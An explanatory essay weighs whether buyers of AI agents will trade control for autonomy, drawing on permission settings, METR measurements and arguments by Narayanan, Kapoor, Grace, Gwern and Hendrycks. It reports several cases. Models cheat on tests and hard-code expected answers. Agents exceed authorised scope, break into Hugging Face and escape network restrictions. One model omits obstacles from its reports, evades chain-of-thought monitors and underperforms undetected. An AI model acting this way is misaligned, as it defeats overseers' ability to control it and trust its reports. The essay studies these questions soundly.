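# Commercial demand for AI autonomy and commercial demand for control

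## What autonomy and control mean to a buyer of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Most of the early buyers work in software. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that the AI developer Anthropic sampled from its public API for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic says people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These buyers want an agent that finishes long tasks with little supervision. They also want to know what it will do, stop it when it goes wrong and correct what it did. How well these two wishes fit together matters beyond the software industry, because one argument for optimism about AI risk relies on buyers wanting control.

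### A session with a billing agent

An imaginary company's billing software charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month. A developer tells a coding agent to find the fault, fix it and show that the fix works. The agent takes 200 actions. In 120 of them it only reads files, code and logs, in 40 it edits files, and in 35 it runs the company's tests. The other five reach beyond the developer's own copy of the code. The agent downloads a software package, sends its changes to the team's shared code, runs a script that corrects balances in the live customer database, emails the affected customers and restarts the live billing service.

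Each of these actions is a tool call. The AI model inside the agent can only produce text, so it requests an action by writing the name of a tool ("run a command") and the details (the command itself) in a fixed format. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. A company can therefore build controls into the surrounding program, where they don't depend on the model behaving as intended. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules, while the developer's written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

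Before the program carries out a call, it checks the call in a set order, which Anthropic documents for developers who build their own agents. A "deny" rule blocks the call. If no deny rule applies, the program checks the permission mode, a general setting for the session, and then any "allow" rules, with which the developer has approved particular tools in advance. If the call is still undecided, the agent pauses and displays a permission request showing the command, and the developer permits or refuses it.

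How often that happens depends on the setting. Anthropic's table of permission modes lists what runs without a request in each mode. Applying it to the billing session gives roughly these counts.

| Setting | What runs without a request | Requests in the billing session |
|---|---|---|
| Strict per-action approval | Nothing | 200 |
| Manual mode | Reading | 80 |
| Mode that accepts edits | Reading and file edits | 40 |
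| The same mode, with an allow rule for the tests | Reading, file edits and test runs | 5 |
| Auto mode | Everything, while a second AI model checks actions in the background | Few or none |
| Mode that bypasses permissions | Everything that no deny rule blocks | 0 |

Strict per-action approval means that a person must permit each action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code's Manual mode is less strict, because the agent can open files without approval. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions now start in Manual mode only when nothing else has set the starting mode.

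Besides responding to permission requests, a developer can interrupt the agent while it works, answer its questions, and review its finished changes before they join the shared code. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. When people interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

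### What the agent does alone and what it could do alone

Autonomy here means how much an agent does between human decisions. In the billing session, the developer sets the autonomy, regardless of the agent's skill. With the same model, the agent averages two or three actions per decision if she answers 80 requests and about forty if she answers five.

Capability is what the model could do if left alone. The best-known measure of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly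 five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May 2026, reached roughly 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described that result as the upper edge of METR's range.

METR cautions about that number because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. A test with few long tasks cannot distinguish a model that manages 16 hours of work from one that manages 40. Near the ceiling, analysts' small decisions also begin to matter. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In November 2026, METR tried to measure longer horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) by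 adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some work but did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean 16 hours of unsupervised work, as METR itself warns. An agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, and nobody interacts with it during the test. Anthropic's figures for actual use are much lower. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and had fallen somewhat by mid-February.

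Anthropic concluded that users grant its models less latitude than the models can handle, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". Its usage data offer some direct support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest turns also grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they would have jumped if capability alone had driven the growth. But Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in users granting it more latitude, and it concedes that turn length and time horizon are not directly comparable.

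Part of the gap may be sound judgment on the buyers' side. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, unlike much paid work. *Research acceleration* (2026) measured OpenAI's agents on tasks from the company's own researchers. In October, the agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's own figure for Mythos Preview at the same success rate is around four hours. The billing fault is probably closer to METR's tasks than to research, since a test can show whether an invoice is right.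 A buyer who wants an agent to redesign the company's pricing should expect much less than the chart suggests.

### Four kinds of control

Controllability is how far people can predict a system, instruct it, stop it, and correct or undo what it did. An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

Today's agents are hard to predict. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A manager could work comfortably with such an agent if she knew beforehand which tasks fell into which group, but usually she does not. The billing agent may also make the same repair in a different way each time it runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) attributes this to the language model, which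 proposes actions from a probability distribution whose unlikely end includes unsafe ones.

An agent that follows instructions does what the developer asked by the means she allowed. Suppose she tells the billing agent to make a failing test pass without changing the test. If the agent rewrites the test, it reaches the goal but breaks the instruction. METR found this kind of behaviour in June 2026 when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard set-up. The model's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating that a single number would have had little meaning. Disobedience therefore also makes a buyer's estimate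 of an agent's capability unreliable.

The developer can stop the billing agent by pressing one key. She loses nothing if she does this during its first 120 actions. But if she stops it while its script is correcting balances in the live database, some customers will have new balances and others old ones, which may leave the company worse off than if she had let the script finish. She also has to be watching, and she won't be if she started the session before going home.

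The 40 file edits are easy to reverse because programmers keep every earlier version of their code, but the emails to customers are not. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would contain one or two. That average is less reassuring for a company that runs a thousand sessions a day than for someone who runs an agent once. The estimate also relies on Claude's classifications of single actions, made without access to the whole session.

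An agent can have one of these properties without the others. It might follow every instruction exactly, but if the developer's instruction was wrong ("refund everyone who changed plans in March"), the company has to try to recover several thousand refunds. Another agent might be erratic and inclined to ignore instructions, yet do no lasting harm because it works on a copy that the company can throw away.

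### Where autonomy and control conflict

Autonomy and control conflict directly when a person must approve every action. The agent takes only one action per human decision, which is the least autonomy an agent can have, and giving it more means the person approves less of what it does.

If the billing agent works in a test copy of the company's systems, with invented customers and no connection to the live database or the mail server, it can take its 195 reads, edits and test runs without asking permission. The developer can stop it at any point and lose only time, and if she dislikes the result she can delete the copy. She has gained autonomy and kept two of the four properties in full, stopping and undoing. She can't predict the agent's actions any better, but that matters less. However, a test copy cannot refund a real customer, and it will not reveal faults that appear only with real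 data. Somebody still has to decide about the five actions that affect the outside world.

Luo and Leon-Garcia generalise the idea by proposing that the builder of an application define a "behavioral envelope" in advance, which sets out what the application may do and when it must pause for a person. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, and the agent reasons freely within them. Claude Code's deny rules are similar but simpler, and Anthropic notes that they hold in every mode, including the one that skips permission requests. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of selected mechanisms, but it cannot show whether an ordinary company can write limits tight enough to protect it and loose enough to leave the agent useful.

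How much autonomy and control appear to conflict also depends on how autonomy is defined. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's autonomy from its code by two attributes, its impact and the oversight over it. On such a scale, more oversight means less autonomy by definition, and running the agent on a test copy presumably lowers the score too, since it limits the agent's impact. This may suit a regulator who wants to know how dangerous an agent is, but it is less helpful for asking whether a buyer can have both autonomy and control, because part of the answer is built into the measure. Defining autonomy as the amount of work an agent does between human decisions leaves that question open.

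Newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because agents go wrong more often when given more autonomy or harder tasks.

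### The argument from commercial demand

Sellers know that buyers want both autonomy and control. OpenAI launched its flagship model in September 2026 with the promise that customers could delegate tasks with greater confidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra* supports that promise with a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The result comes from the seller and covers only one kind of overstepping, but it shows that OpenAI uses control as a selling point.

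The controllability argument predicts this behaviour. According to this argument, nobody pays for an AI system they cannot control, so companies must make AI controllable to sell it. Commercial demand would therefore keep AI under human control as it becomes more capable.

Once buyers also pay for autonomy, the strength of the argument depends on whether the value of autonomy leads them to use less per-action approval, and whether they settle for less control than the argument needs. The argument would survive if a company gave up per-action approval but still controlled its agents through test copies, firm limits and review of the finished work. It would fail if buyers were content with control that handles honest mistakes but would not stop an AI system that tried to defeat it. The billing company has no obvious reason to pay for control that would stop such a system, since it wants correct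 invoices.

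## The view that buyers will only pay for AI they can control

The controllability argument usually takes up a sentence or two inside a longer case for optimism about AI. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. An AI system that its buyer cannot control costs the buyer money, through errors, repairs and lost customers.
2. Buyers can tell how controllable a product is before they come to depend on it.
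3. Sellers therefore compete on control and spend money on improving it.
4. The methods that make products controllable will also keep more capable systems under control.

If all four premises are true, AI companies will keep AI under human control as a normal part of selling it. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that AI products will be controllable. Premise 4 extends the conclusion to systems that could do far more damage than any product now on sale.

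### Who holds it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed version of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they treat AI as a tool whose effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because of market forces. Their reason is premise 1: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

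People who hold this view don't expect a person to approve every action. They think per-action approval loses much of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. But they see per-action approval as one extreme among many forms of control. A company can also monitor a system while it runs, audit it, limit its access to what its task requires, or install a circuit breaker, which stops the system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. In the billing session, a circuit breaker might halt the repair script once it had changed more than 500 balances. A buyer who stops approving actions may therefore have switched to other kinds of control that suit an agent better.

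Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, and that this makes systems harder to follow and control. They expect the resulting risks to hold companies back. They also think companies hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable on lesser ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it more important work.

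Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "pursuing goals" covers very different AI systems. She is replying to an assumption, common among people who fear an AI takeover, that the market will favour systems that pursue goals. A utility maximiser scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the best expected score. It is dangerous because it has a reason to acquire any resource that would help it. What Grace calls a "weak pseudo-agent" makes some result more likely without searching for strange new ways to bring it about. Her example is a system that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules.

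Grace argues that buyers have reasons to choose AI that falls well short of a utility maximiser. Buyers can rarely say exactly what they want. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous, as those who fear AI takeover believe, then milder versions should cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which buyers will also dislike. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to favour systems that do much of what users want without side effects that outweigh the benefits.

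Grace sketched one future, now out of date, in which most demand was for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Buyers have since moved on to agents, as the writer Gwern Branwen predicted in 2016, but a coding agent that works for an hour on a billing fault is still a long way from a utility maximiser. Grace also sketched a future in which AI systems plan and strategise within their jobs but pursue no wider goals, and that still describes most commercial use.

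Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both AI researchers, are the most optimistic of the group. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they suggest that AI is profitable mainly because it is more controllable than human labour. Employers can influence workers only from outside, through instructions, pay and example, whereas AI developers can read and change every number inside a model. During training, an algorithm works out how each number contributed to a result and adjusts them all to produce a better one. Developers can also copy a model, run it thousands of times in the same situation and reset it. Pope and Belrose think a secret plan against humans would not survive training, because the algorithm would repurpose the parts of the model that produced the plan to improve its performance. Their argument gives a reason to believe premise 4, and Grace's argument about demand does not.

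### InstructGPT and the value of following instructions

The best historical evidence for premise 3 comes from InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned only to predict the next piece of text. A customer who typed a question might get more questions back, because questions often appear in lists.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which OpenAI's customers had submitted, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly.

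People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people chose InstructGPT's output about 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers and later used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

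This is strong evidence that following instructions is worth a lot to users and that, in 2022, a seller could provide it cheaply. It is weaker evidence about control in general. The judges were contractors whom OpenAI had hired and briefed, and they were comparing pieces of text, so they never had to stop a running system or undo damage. Following instructions also did not make the model safe. When prompted for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

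A chatbot that does what the user asked is a better chatbot, so OpenAI didn't have to trade control against usefulness with chatbots, but it often does with agents. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle leaves work unfinished, and one that continues without asking may do something its user never allowed.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over this problem. The model was to be used in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

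The model had also improved in a way buyers would welcome. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, and said it remained difficult to do both. OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the regression, so outsiders can't say whether training for persistence was to blame.

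Buyers cannot have forced the decision directly, because none of them had the model. The press accounts do not attribute it to a regulator either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but it has no power to block a release. OpenAI said it made the decision because the model had missed the company's internal bar for safety and alignment, which Jain called particularly high for models that go to users.

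That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's standards and its commercial interests are hard to separate. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 25 September, three days before the announcement, it disclosed that another agent had escaped its network restrictions. OpenAI might have expected one more incident to drive customers away, and so set a high bar before any customer asked for it. If so, the case supports the controllability argument, because expected customer demand would have shaped the decision. But fear of lawsuits or new laws, or sincere concern about the model, could also have led OpenAI to set a high bar.

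OpenAI's next steps help to show how high the bar was. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The report included tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

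OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "blocker deception", reports that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work, then released a successor that was worse in a closely related respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than the shelved model, since the card compares it only with GPT-6 Astra here. But OpenAI's release standard evidently allows some loss of control in exchange for a better product.

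OpenAI's marketing changed as well. In September, the company had introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better results at lower cost, and its contents list puts safety and alignment after professional documents, web design, coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI still advertised one kind of control, the kind that had made InstructGPT attractive, by telling customers that the new model's slides and spreadsheets follow their directions more closely. Staying within authorised limits got less prominence, perhaps because OpenAI had no improvement to advertise. Two launch pages are thin evidence about an industry, but they suggest that sellers promote the forms of control that customers notice in the finished work.

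### How much control, and against what

The claim that buyers want control leaves open how much they want. A buyer will normally pay for more control until the next improvement costs more than the losses it prevents. Given Premise 1, buyers will pay for a fair amount of control when the losses are their own. If the billing agent refunds the wrong customers, the company loses money and will spend some to prevent a repeat.

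The incentive to pay for control weakens when other people bear the losses. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a runaway agent does $50 million of damage, nearly all of it to other companies. The expected damage is $5,000 a year. But the billing company has only $1 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $100 a year. It would turn down a $1,000-a-year safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $5,000 a year in expected damage.

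Grace expects the market to produce more AI agency than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the user, but she sees no reason to think the result would be a very high degree of agency. Narayanan and Kapoor write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and mention garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Companies in these industries could pass the costs of poor safety on to others until regulators made them bear those costs themselves.

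Narayanan and Kapoor reply that market forces will provide an adequate incentive in many cases, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They also want to spread AI among many organisations to limit the harm any single failure can do. They concede that a company that controlled an agent on almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophe before its carelessness put it out of business. This position is reasonable, but it is no longer the controllability argument stated above. If regulators must supply the control that buyers won't pay for, then optimism depends on regulators acting in time. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators will usually have time, because companies adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious.

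### What buyers can see

Premise 2 is weaker, and one of the best counterexamples comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors' own diagnoses. Hospitals could not have learned this from Epic's test results, but they eventually found out from experience with patients.

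Buyers of AI agents face a similar difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's own test of overstepping, but worse in AISI's simulations. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Sometimes it continued after testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

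These results need not contradict each other. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and on cyberattack scenarios, which few buyers will set up. It also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. A buyer who wants an agent for ordinary programming could reasonably give that figure more weight than AISI's results. But she needs to know about all three tests and understand how they differ before she can say which model is easier to control.

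Buyers learn best from failures they can see and trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor find that safety and commercial success went together in driverless cars, where a crash is easy to attribute. In social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, competition pushed companies towards more aggressive algorithms. A wrong invoice is more like a car crash, because customers will soon report it to the company that sent it. A security hole that an agent leaves in a company's code may go unnoticed for years, and even then the company may be unable to tell whether the agent or one of its programmers put it there.

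Buyers also have little direct influence over systems that are not yet for sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal OpenAI evaluation, and the agent in the September incident was still in training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that agent used a flaw in the network restrictions to reach a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Defenders of the view can answer that developers use their own models and are harmed by such failures, as OpenAI was when it paused its training, but a company's wish to control its own experiments is a different incentive from its customers' wish for a controllable product.

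### From controllable products to more capable systems

Premise 4 holds only if the methods behind today's products keep working as models improve. One method is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. If the model writes that it is about to break a rule, a monitoring program can raise an alarm.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Astra had more control over what appeared there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.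 GPT-6 Astra therefore improved the kind of control that customers can observe but weakened the kind needed against a deceptive model.

Pope and Belrose could reply that these tests measure what a model can do on request, and that a model with no inclination to deceive won't use the skill. OpenAI gave a similar caveat, saying that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But this reply depends on training having given the model the right inclinations, and developers judge that largely from how it behaves in tests. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's observation that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Developers can read every number inside the model, as Pope and Belrose point out, but they do not yet understand most of what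 the numbers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply depends less on the model's character. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", albeit an important one, and expect advances in AI to improve its detection. They rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as tight access rights and secure infrastructure, which would limit a deceptive system as well as a clumsy one. Many companies already pay for these defences to keep out human criminals, so they are the most promising way to connect ordinary commercial demand to safety from more capable AI.

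It is less clear whether customers would pay for the rest. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A rival could skip this monitoring and charge less, and the billing company would have trouble telling the difference from its invoices.

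## The view that buyers will give up control to get autonomy

Companies save computing power when they stop monitoring their agents, and save people's time when they stop asking them to approve each action. Critics of the controllability argument think few buyers will resist the time savings for long. Some also expect AI that acts on its own to become more intelligent than AI that only advises.

### Why buyers might prefer systems that act

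Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to make advanced AI safe by limiting it to advice. A "tool AI" recommends the best action to a person, who decides whether to take it, while an "agent AI" takes the action itself. Google Maps is the usual example of a tool, since it suggests a route and the user drives. An agent that must get a person's approval for every action is close to a tool.

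Gwern's first argument is about speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process helps only as much as the remaining steps allow. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Suppose the billing agent needs 20 minutes for its 200 actions and the developer takes 15 seconds to consider each one. Her approvals add 50 minutes, so the session lasts 70. A new model that works ten times as fast cuts the session to 52 minutes, but without approvals it would take two. Approvals therefore make the session 3.5 times as long with the old model and 26 times as long with the new one, and this ratio keeps growing as models get faster.

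The person may also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players chose among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing the openings. Chess suits his argument because every game has a clear result and a lost game does no damage elsewhere. A company can't as easily measure whether its staff improve an agent's decisions.

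Gwern's other economic point is that buyers want results. For example, people who ask for directions want to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. He expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

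### Why acting might make a system more intelligent

A buyer might still accept a slower tool if its advice were just as good, but Gwern thinks the advice would usually be worse. An agent can always choose to just answer the question, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. This argument assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless.

Gwern counts many things as actions, including a model's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to train on. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn faster if it can select more cats than if it can't choose its examples. AI systems can also search for better designs for other AI systems, or run experiments and learn from the results. The Go program AlphaGo learned to predict moves from records of human games, but it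 became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern concedes that such methods are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

Most of these choices do not conflict with human approval. Deciding how long to think or which photographs to study has no effect outside the computer, so the billing company can let the model do this and still require permission before it sends an email. The conflict arises when the system must act in the real world to learn. Gwern's argument from intelligence therefore gives AI developers a strong reason to train models by letting them act, often in simulations, but gives buyers a weaker reason to stop approving the finished model's actions.

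The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious case that planning agents will be useful. He defines planning as using a model of the world to choose actions that will achieve an objective. Launching a profitable product or designing an experiment seems to require this, as do many of the smaller tasks involved. He also suggests that training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate many different jobs, even if each job could be done without one. He compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Customers might prefer fire-resistant tables, and even pay more for them, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to make flammable ones. Buyers could likewise want controllable AI but get something less controllable because it is cheaper to build.

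Carlsmith cautions that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need to do a human task. He adds that a company could divide a chief executive's planning among several limited systems, one to propose plans, another to predict earnings and a third to judge whether each plan is legal, with people doing some of the steps. But he thinks faster AI would create pressure to remove the people, because they would slow down the rest of the process.

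Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book, they write that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense, users want them and investors are excited. They also doubt that a company could sell docile tools if it wanted to, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it act on its own initiative. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Neither Anthropic nor its users wanted this. Such cheating makes a product worse, so sellers have had a commercial reason to remove it, but METR still found a great deal of it in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

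### How competition could force cautious companies to follow

Competition may push buyers to give up control they would rather keep. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company's staff check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as a request for a new marketing campaign, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to do the same lose out to those that do.

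An example with invented numbers shows the conditions this view requires. Two billing companies each make a profit of $10 million a year. Each spends $2 million on approving its agents' actions, and without approval each would lose $1 million to errors. If only one company drops approval, its faster service also takes $2 million of profit from its rival, so it makes $13 million and the rival makes $8 million. The rival then drops approval too. Neither is now faster, and competition forces them to pass the $2 million saving on to customers as lower prices, which leaves each company with $9 million. Both would have preferred that both keep approval, but a company that kept it alone would make only $8 million.

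If unapproved errors cost $6 million instead, the first company to drop approval would make only $8 million, so neither would drop it. Competition can therefore remove approval only where speed wins customers and where the errors cost the company little, appear slowly or harm someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect strict approval to lose out, but unlike Hendrycks, they expect companies to keep other forms of control.

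Hendrycks thinks competition will also affect which AI systems spread. He argues that AI agents will meet the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants multiply. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better and companies will copy it.

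His historical evidence is the change from programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to deep learning. Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect. Deep-learning systems replaced such programs because they performed better, although people understand them less. This is good evidence that developers will give up understanding for performance, but it is weak evidence about whether they will prefer agents that break rules. InstructGPT also spread because it performed better, and its advantage came from doing what users asked.

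Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems become selfish. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage and possibly become uncompetitive. Regulation adds to this disadvantage because employers must pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI.

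Kulveit and colleagues also challenge the idea that customers will keep AI under control. Customers have influence because they have money, and most of them earn it by working. If AI does most of the work, people will have less to spend unless governments redistribute income, and companies will have less reason to care what they want. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this. The forecast depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people across most of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption.

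### RAND's estimate of what autonomy is worth

Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much an economy would gain from autonomous AI. He compared two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any human job and can multiply as companies buy more computing power. The main difference lies in how each economy produces its output:

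- Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
- Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many human workers each agent is worth, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. Doubling the effective workforce raises output by about 57% if capital and technology stay the same. In Tool World the workforce can grow only as fast as the population, at 0.5% to 0.7% a year. In Agent World it grows with investment in computers, and the agents also improve technology by doing research.

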